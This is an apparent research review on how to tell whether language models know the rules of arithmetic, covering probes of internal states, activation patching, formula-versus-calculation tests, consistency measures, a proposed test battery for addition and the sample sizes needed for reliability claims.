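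The check makes it unlikely that the probes did the whole sum, but they may have done the last part. By the late layers, the model may have computed that the hundreds digits of 147 and 255 add up to 3 and that a carry is likely. A probe could learn to combine these pieces better than the model does. Sun and colleagues favor a similar explanation, in which the model holds partial, noisy information about the answer that the probe refines and the model fails to decode fully. If so, the model contains parts of the calculation but not the finished answer, 402.

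Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn rather than on the information in the model. In a control task, researchers give the inputs random labels, so the probe can succeed only by learning the labels itself. They then subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), if the difference is small, we can't tell whether the probe found something meaningful in the model.

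For addition, researchers could assign an arbitrary digit to each pair of hundreds digits, such as 7 for 1 and 2, and train the same probe on the same internal states. If the probe learned these arbitrary digits almost as well as the true ones, its success with the true digits would be weak evidence that the model had computed them.

Another objection is that error detectors may only recognise hard sums. In about one random sum in ten, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the ones. If all of Gemma's errors occurred in such sums, someone who saw only the question could predict an error whenever the tens digits added up to 9. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this rule would catch every error and wrongly flag about a tenth of the correct answers, for an accuracy of about 95%. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with guessing,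 which gets 50%, so we don't know how much better they are than a rule like this.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested the objection by predicting one model's errors from another model's internal state. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own state predicted its errors better than the other model's state did. In mathematics it had no advantage, so a probe can predict a model's mathematical errors without information found only in that model. But these were general mathematics problems, and the probes read the state at the end of the question. The objection is also weaker against probes that read the correct digit, because knowing that a sum is hard doesn't tell you the answer.

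### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

The best-known evidence for hidden knowledge comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowing a fact as ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and measure the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They take the scores either from the model's output probabilities, which measure the knowledge it expresses, or from a probe of its internal state.

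One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The two correct answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probabilities for producing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs. Its probabilities for calling each answer true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

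The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and collected 1,000 answers to each. On average, the probes detected 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

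In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had a probe choose among 30 answers from the same model. The probe helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, in some cases raising accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They conclude that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. However, when probes trained on one kind of task were tested on another, they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, which may explain why Sun and colleagues' detectors, trained on bare sums, also worked on word problems.

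Both studies are mainly about facts, although Orgad and colleagues included one set of mathematics problems. A model can recognise an obscure author only if it learned something about that author in training, but it has to work out a new sum when it sees it. If the calculation goes wrong, there may be no correct total inside the model to find. For sums, recognition is also weaker evidence that the model already had the right answer. A model that rejects 401 as the total of 147 and 255 may be relying only on the rule that two odd numbers have an even sum. If it accepts 402, it may have done the calculation only after seeing that answer.

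Some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, though only half of them did. A probe of the model's internals ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking them by how far the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" worked 89% of the time. The output scores therefore separated valid from invalid conclusions quite well, but they were biased far too much toward yes. Correcting for this bias raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the probe.

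Another of their tasks is closer to addition. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct, which requires adding up the moves. When the path was short, the probe told right positions from wrong ones somewhat better than the model's scores did. When the path was too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, neither the probe nor the scores did much better than chance, so the model seems not to have had the correct answer internally.

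### Present, usable and used

A model's internal state may contain the right answer even though the model can't use it. The answer may also be usable without affecting what the model writes. To show that the answer is present, researchers need a probe that finds it when the model's output is wrong, and controls showing that the probe didn't calculate it itself. To show that the model can use the answer, they have to get the model to give it without supplying it. To show that the model does use the answer, they need an intervention, such as activation patching, that has the predicted effect on the output.

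Outside arithmetic, researchers have used probes to find information inside a model and then failed to make the model act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe of Qwen 2.5 7B almost perfectly separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the dangerous ones, and interventions inside the network failed to close the gap. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a probe perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones, but pushing the model's internal state in the direction the probe found barely changed how the model behaved.

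Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, found more usable information inside the model when they tested it on arithmetic word problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 85% of the problems with written working but only 9% when it answered directly. The researchers copied the model's internal state at one token and layer of the written working into a run where it had to answer directly, then let it continue. They repeated this for every token and many layers. For all but six of the roughly 200 problems where the written working had led to a wrong answer, at least one of the copied states led to the right one.

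This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the working for a typical problem allowed nearly 3,000 transplants and only one had to succeed. Most of the successes came when the transplant made the model write out steps again. When it wrote only an answer, it was right 11% of the time. The internal states therefore helped the model solve the problem again, which is different from already containing the solution. Disturbing the network doesn't explain most of this effect, because only 21% of the successful transplants still worked when the researchers replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size.

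In the follow-up *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) raised Llama's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85% by changing the model's state once before it answered. But they designed a separate change for each question, using the known answer to tell which transplants had worked. A single average change for each task gave no improvement. The experiment shows that the model can reach the right answer from some nearby state, but not that it could find that state by itself.

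The best evidence about addition comes from Wen and colleagues, whose probes read the column total and the carry in Qwen3-4B as it added three long numbers. Software added the two readings and replaced the model's digit when it didn't match the result. The method didn't use the true answer to the sum being corrected. It fixed 44% of the wrong digits but made 6% of the correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.3%. A more cautious version fixed 30% of the wrong digits and raised accuracy to 89.6%. Asking the model again fixed fewer than one error in a thousand.

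Wen and colleagues take this to confirm that the model keeps the correct information when it gives a wrong answer. That seems true of some errors, but their probes failed to recover the right digit for more than half of all errors. They fixed 69% of the wrong digits when they took only the column total from a probe and supplied the true carry, and 65% when they took only the carry from a probe and supplied the true column total. Either piece may therefore be unreadable when the model makes a mistake.

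Ordinary software did the final addition in these corrections, so they don't show that the model could have used the information. A more direct method changed the model's internal state and let the model choose the digit. It fixed 31% of the errors, which is better evidence that the model can sometimes use the information it has.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the carry information affects what the model writes. They used columns whose digits summed to a number ending in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. Pushing the model's internal state towards a higher carry made it write 5 instead of 4, and pushing towards a lower carry made it write 4 instead of 5. In their examples, a small push corrected a wrong digit, but changing a secure correct digit took a larger one.

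The model seems to use its estimate of the carry even when it answers wrongly. On this account, a model answers 302 to 147 + 255 because its estimate of the carry into the hundreds fell just short of 1, not because it worked out 402 and then ignored it. A probe may still recover the correct hundreds digit, 4, because the internal state is so close to the one that would have produced it.

The models in these experiments on addition have only 2 to 4 billion parameters. Researchers have studied larger models mostly on other tasks. Ashuach and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen3-32B as in smaller models. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but uses only factual questions. Outside researchers can't run such probes on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the models' internal states.

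## How to test knowledge of the rule separately from reliable calculation

When people showed the writer Gwern Branwen questions that GPT-3 had got wrong, Branwen often found a different prompt that worked. In *GPT 3*, Branwen (2020) concluded that prompting can show that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. For Branwen, the question is "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." Branwen compares this with an IQ test, which a child can hardly pass by accident but can easily fail by being bored or disliking the psychologist.

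Some of GPT-3's failures came from the way people tested it. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon, a text game built on a modified version of the model, to look for questions GPT-3 couldn't answer. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the failed questions, it solved half of them. Its arithmetic also improved greatly when people wrote numbers with commas, which changed how the software split them into tokens.

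A failure can still be evidence of ignorance. In another of Branwen's tests, the answer was always 0 or 1, and GPT-3 gave the two almost exactly equal probabilities however many solved examples the prompt contained. This is much stronger evidence than a wrong answer, because even a weak grasp of the task should have made the right answer slightly more probable. Branwen advises ruling out a poor prompt, awkward tokens, random sampling and too little room for text before concluding that a model can't do something.

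One correct answer is better evidence that a model knows a fact than that it knows a rule. If a model names the author of an obscure book, it almost certainly knows who wrote it. If it adds two twenty-digit numbers correctly, it can't have guessed, but many faulty methods also give the right total for some sums.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Barman and colleagues found that a language model often got the right answer without following the rule in its prompt. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, a procedure for adding two numbers from right to left. Each step adds the last digit of each number and the carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and removes the two digits used. The model had to write down the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far at every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps were correct in only 24 of those 90.

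For 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the right digits each time but kept putting a 0 at the front of the answer. Its last step would have given 100,000, but it wrote the correct total, 96,460. In sums of up to 50 digits, it removed the right digits in more than 99.9% of steps but got the carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as it would have by always writing the same carry.

The model must have had another way of finding the totals. Its right answers were good evidence that it could add five-digit numbers, but not that it had followed the procedure. The prompt may still have helped with longer numbers. At 35 digits, the model got 39% of sums right with the procedure, 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it chose its own steps. Perhaps writing out the remaining digits helped it keep the columns aligned. The experiment doesn't show that the model could never follow such a procedure,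 because the researchers had switched off its reasoning mode and the strict format for recording each step was an extra demand.

Correct answers can be even more misleading when a question has only two possible answers. Barman and colleagues also supplied rules for geometry problems with yes-or-no answers. OLMo 2 32B answered 57% of them correctly, though random guessing would get about half right. It gave both the right answer and sound working on only 18%.

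### Writing a formula and using it

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues tested separately whether a model could find a rule and whether it could calculate with it. They paired each of 214 school word problems with a problem that had a different story and different numbers but the same formula. In one original problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula for her earnings is (a − b − c) × d. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 53 and 89 for its own use, and sells the rest for $17 each, for a total of $3,485.

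The researchers asked models to solve the second problem directly and, separately, to write a formula for the first problem and apply it to the numbers in the second. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% directly and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%, so a test of direct answers alone would have made them look almost equal. When they had to write and apply a formula, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%.

The researchers then increased the largest number in each problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 problems. It applied 181 of these formulas correctly with the ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the larger ones. The decline was even steeper for Llama 3.1 70B, whose overall score for writing and applying a formula fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote more than 85% of the formulas correctly.

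Barman and colleagues treat this as evidence that writing a rule is not enough to show that a model can follow it. They are right, but the difficulty seems to be arithmetic with large numbers rather than the use of formulas. Qwen3-32B scored only 36.4% when it solved the large-number problems directly. This rose to 45.3% when the prompt listed the values the model had received with its formula, close to the 43.5% it scored with the formula. The models also had reasoning mode switched off and limited room for their answers, so these errors could still be failures of execution.

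Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, reached a similar conclusion by testing the two tasks separately. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models either to write the expression that would solve a problem or to calculate the value of a given expression. Without written working, the models were better at writing expressions than at calculating. Written working raised the accuracy of four models by an average of 59 percentage points on calculation, but by only 7 points on writing expressions with letters in place of numbers.

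When the arithmetic is easy, a model can do better at calculating the answer than at writing the formula. Barman and colleagues found that on word problems needing only addition or subtraction, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90% of the time but the expected formula only 65% of the time. Their marking could reject an equivalent formula written differently. Even so, some much smaller models did better on formulas than on numbers after seeing five examples. A score on one task is therefore a poor substitute for a score on the other.

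### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

A model that applies a rule correctly once may fail on the next example. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,600 puzzles made of small coloured grids. In each puzzle, three examples show how one grid changes into another, such as every object inside a box turning green. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, got at least one grid right in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%.

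The model's average accuracy was 63.48%. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every grid, it would have got all ten grids right in about 1% of puzzles and at least one right in nearly all of them. It actually got all ten right far more often, and none right in about 7% of puzzles. In the remaining 70%, it got some but not all right. It seems to have handled some rules reliably and missed others completely.

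A partial success could mean that the model knew the rule but made a mistake applying it, or that it had settled on a wrong rule that happened to work for some grids. Many wrong rules can fit three examples. A small network got all ten grids right in 2% of the puzzles when the researchers trained it on three examples of each, and in 58% when they trained it on 24. Impossible puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and at least one model got all ten grids right in 69% of them. A model doing addition doesn't have to infer the rule from three examples, but partial success is just as ambiguous there.

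*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used similar puzzles to test five uses of the same rule. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether examples fitted it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. On the usual test, which requires only the final grid, Kimi K2.5 scored 63% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 73%. But Kimi passed all five of the other tests on 39% of puzzles, while MiniMax did so on 21%.

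A model's score for passing every test is bound to be lower than its scores on the separate tests. A model that passes each of five tests 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore compared each model's score for passing all five tests with the product of its five separate scores. Every model scored higher than this product, as we would expect if some puzzles are easier than others on all the tests.

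On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in every form, the researchers also found that five different tests revealed a failure 25.5% of the time, while one test repeated five times did so 20.2% of the time. This is modest support for using different tests, since the difference almost disappeared when the researchers left out one of the five kinds.

Beger and colleagues also found that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on other tests agreed with that program only about a fifth of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems for their view that models state a rule without being able to use it consistently, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, whether the model misunderstood the rule or merely slipped.

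### A test battery for addition

For addition, researchers could combine the tests in the table below. The examples use the same sum where possible, so that differences in the scores come from the task rather than the numbers. Each test should start in a new conversation, or the model may copy from an earlier answer.

| Test | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Explain how to add two whole numbers of any length | Describing the procedure |
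| Find the error | Check working that gives 147 + 255 = 392 | Recognising a missed carry |
| Set up the sum | A shop sells 147 red pens and 255 blue ones. Write the sum for the total | Seeing that the situation calls for addition |
| Answer directly | Give only the total of 147 + 255 | Calculating without written steps |
| Answer with written working | Add 147 and 255 column by column | Carrying out the steps with room to write |
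| Answer with a calculator | Use the calculator to add 147 and 255 | Entering the right numbers and copying the result |
| Repeat the sum | Ask for 147 + 255 twenty times | Separating occasional errors from recurring ones |
| Vary the length | Compare 147 + 255 with 21,147 + 32,255 | The effect of length when close carries stay the same |
| Use new symbols | Translate the symbols, then add with them | Using the rule without familiar digits |

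A model can copy a description of the rule from its training text, so the first test needs follow-up questions about single columns. For example, researchers can ask what to write and what to carry when the digits are 4 and 5 and the incoming carry is 1. There are only 200 such questions, so researchers can ask them all.

In the error-finding test, half of the worked sums should be correct. Some of the correct ones should use an unusual layout, to check whether the model mistakes unusual for wrong. Psychologists had a puppet count correctly in unusual ways for the same reason. The errors should include plausible totals. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that four small models looked for errors mainly by checking whether the numbers in a solution matched. That method would catch "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples", but it could miss "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane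 has 16 apples", where the wrong total appears twice.

A model can also fail this test even though it can do the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models they studied checked the solution in their middle layers but mostly calculated the total in later ones, too late for the check to use it. When they copied activity from later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at finding errors. A low score may therefore only mean that the model doesn't compare its own total with the one it is checking, though a high score is still good evidence of conceptual knowledge.

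A test of whether a model can set up a calculation needs some problems that call for subtraction and some that contain an irrelevant number. Otherwise, a model could pass by adding all the numbers in each problem. Some evidence suggests that models handle the setup separately from the calculation. In Llama 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of operation emerged around layers 13 and 14, and the calculation began around layer 18. When they copied the internal state for "x − y" into a problem that needed 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2.

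Comparing a model's scores with and without written working shows how much writing out the steps helps it. Barman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short procedures that combined up to five simple operations on small numbers. It got 99.6% of the individual calculations right, but only 27.5% of the final answers when it had to give them directly. When the prompt listed the operations and asked for each intermediate result, it got 97.2% right. The direct score alone would have badly understated what the model could do. Researchers should switch off any hidden reasoning for the direct test, or at least record how many tokens the model used.

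A model with a calculator doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but it still has to enter the right numbers and copy the result. If a model fails when it writes out its working but succeeds with a calculator, it can read the problem and has trouble with the calculation. If it also fails with a calculator, it may have trouble reading or copying long numbers.

Repeated attempts help only if the software picks tokens partly at random, as it normally does. Each repeated sum also needs a similar sum without carries for comparison, such as 142 + 255 for 147 + 255, because a model that guesses at difficult carries will also give varying answers.

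Longer random sums also contain more close carries, the columns that add up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that mistakes on those columns were one of the two main kinds of error, so a model's accuracy can fall with length even if length itself causes no trouble. The two sums in the table have three and five digits, but each has only one close carry, in the tens column. Researchers can lengthen a sum without adding close carries by adding columns with totals well away from 9 and 10. If accuracy still falls, the cause is something else, such as misalignment. They can also keep the length fixed and add close carries. For example, 44,147 + 45,255 has two, because the thousands column also adds up to 9. The lengths should include some that divide evenly into the model's tokens and some that don't, since this affects alignment.

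Before using new symbols, researchers should check that the model can read them. Before testing addition in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) similarly tested whether models could name the number after a given one. For invented symbols, the check could be to have the model translate numbers into ordinary digits and back. Suppose it translates each symbol correctly 99% of the time. A sum of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit total has nine symbols, so translation errors alone would reduce accuracy to about 91%. Only a score well below that would suggest a problem with the addition.

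The letter test by Yan and colleagues had no such check. The new symbols should also not require extra steps such as counting, which Webb and colleagues blamed for GPT-4's errors with scrambled alphabets. If the model's parameters are public, researchers can add a probe for the correct total, as Sun and colleagues did, though this may not show whether the model can use the information the probe detects.

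### Three models with the same score

The next table describes three imaginary models that each get 70% of twenty-digit sums right when they answer directly. Every sum, including the forty-digit ones, has four close carries.

| Test (invented results) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, 20 digits | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct statements of the rule | 98% | 98% | 98% |
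| Worked sums correctly judged right or wrong | 54% | 97% | 96% |
| Word problems set up correctly | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Answers with written working, 20 digits | 73% | 99% | 74% |
| Answers with a calculator | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong sums that come out right on a second attempt | 5% | 70% | 8% |
| Direct answers, 40 digits | 12% | 69% | 31% |
| Short sums in new symbols, after passing the translation test | 9% | 95% | 14% |

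Model A's results support the view that models learn patterns instead of the rule. It can state the rule but does little better than guessing when it has to judge someone else's working. It keeps getting the same sums wrong, and its accuracy falls sharply on longer numbers even though they have no more close carries. Writing out the steps hardly helps, so a lack of room to work out intermediate steps can't explain most of its errors.

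The results for Model B suggest that it knows the rule but sometimes slips when applying it. With written working, nearly all its errors disappear. When it retries a failed sum, it succeeds 70% of the time, the same as on any other sum, as we would expect if its errors were random. Doubling the length of the sums makes almost no difference to its accuracy. Its errors on twenty-digit sums are therefore poor evidence that it lacks the rule, though these results don't prove that it would add thousand-digit numbers correctly.

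Model C can explain the rule and find mistakes in other people's working, but it makes recurring mistakes in its own. This fits the view that explaining and calculating are separate abilities, but C may instead apply the rule well to single columns and lose its place in long working, always at the same awkward points. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving C one column at a time and letting ordinary software keep track of the carries. If its errors then disappeared, C would be closer to B than it first appeared.

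The three models would perform almost identically in a study that used only direct answers, explanations, word problems and a calculator, so the most informative tests are those on which they differ. Most real models would probably show more mixed results than any of these three.

Repeated attempts also show why knowledge and reliability need different measures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that accuracy alone can't distinguish a system that always fails the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They run each task several times, find the share of successes p, and score the system's consistency on that task as (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

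If Model B has a 70% chance of success on every sum, its consistency is only 0.16. A model that always got the same 70% of sums right and the other 30% wrong would have a consistency of 1. This second model might be easier to work with, because users could learn which sums to check. But its recurring errors would be stronger evidence than B's random ones that it lacked part of the rule.

### How many sums a claim of reliability needs

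A few hundred sums are enough to distinguish profiles as different as these. With 200 random sums, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Showing that a model is almost never wrong takes far more sums.

A model that gets each sum wrong with probability p will get n sums right in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so if a model makes no mistakes in n sums, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have performed an operation many times without a particular complication. The rule works well when n is more than 30.

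To support a claim that a model is right 99.9% of the time, researchers need about 3,000 sums without an error, or about 4,700 in total if the model makes one mistake. Short tests leave much more uncertainty. Several leading models got all 20 of the hundred-digit sums right in Mohsenvand's test, but a model with a 14% error rate would do that about one time in twenty.

The sums must be a random sample of those the claim covers, and the trials must be independent. Asking the model 30 sums 100 times each gives 3,000 answers but covers only 30 sums. A perfect record on ten-digit numbers puts no limit on the error rate for twenty-digit numbers, or for the same numbers in a different format.

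### Average accuracy and the worst cases

Even 3,000 random sums can miss a serious fault. Suppose a model adds ten-digit numbers perfectly, except that it always fails when a carry has to pass through at least five columns in a row, each with two digits that add up to 9. A random sum has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of containing such a chain, so the model's average accuracy would be about 99.998%. It would get through 3,000 random sums without an error about 93% of the time, even though anyone who needed sums with these chains would get a wrong answer every time.

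Average accuracy depends on how common each kind of sum is in the test, which may not match how common it is in use. Researchers should therefore state the mix of sums behind the average and separately report the lowest accuracy among groups chosen in advance, such as long carry chains or numbers of unequal length. Each group needs its own trials, so showing 99.9% accuracy in ten groups would take about 30,000 sums without an error. If one group does much worse than the rest, they should test it again with new sums, because the lowest of ten scores will often be low partly by chance.

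Rabanser and colleagues keep safety failures out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on average. They cite aviation, where the target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. A wrong sum is rarely catastrophic, but when many totals feed into one result, a single error can matter as much as average accuracy.

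A model's worst cases can also reveal more about what it knows than its average accuracy does. A model that always fails on long carry chains lacks part of the addition rule, even though its average is 99.998%. Another model might get only 99% of sums right but make its mistakes at random, no more often on long chains than on other sums, and correct nearly all of them on a second attempt. The second model is less reliable on ordinary sums, but the evidence that it knows the rule is stronger.
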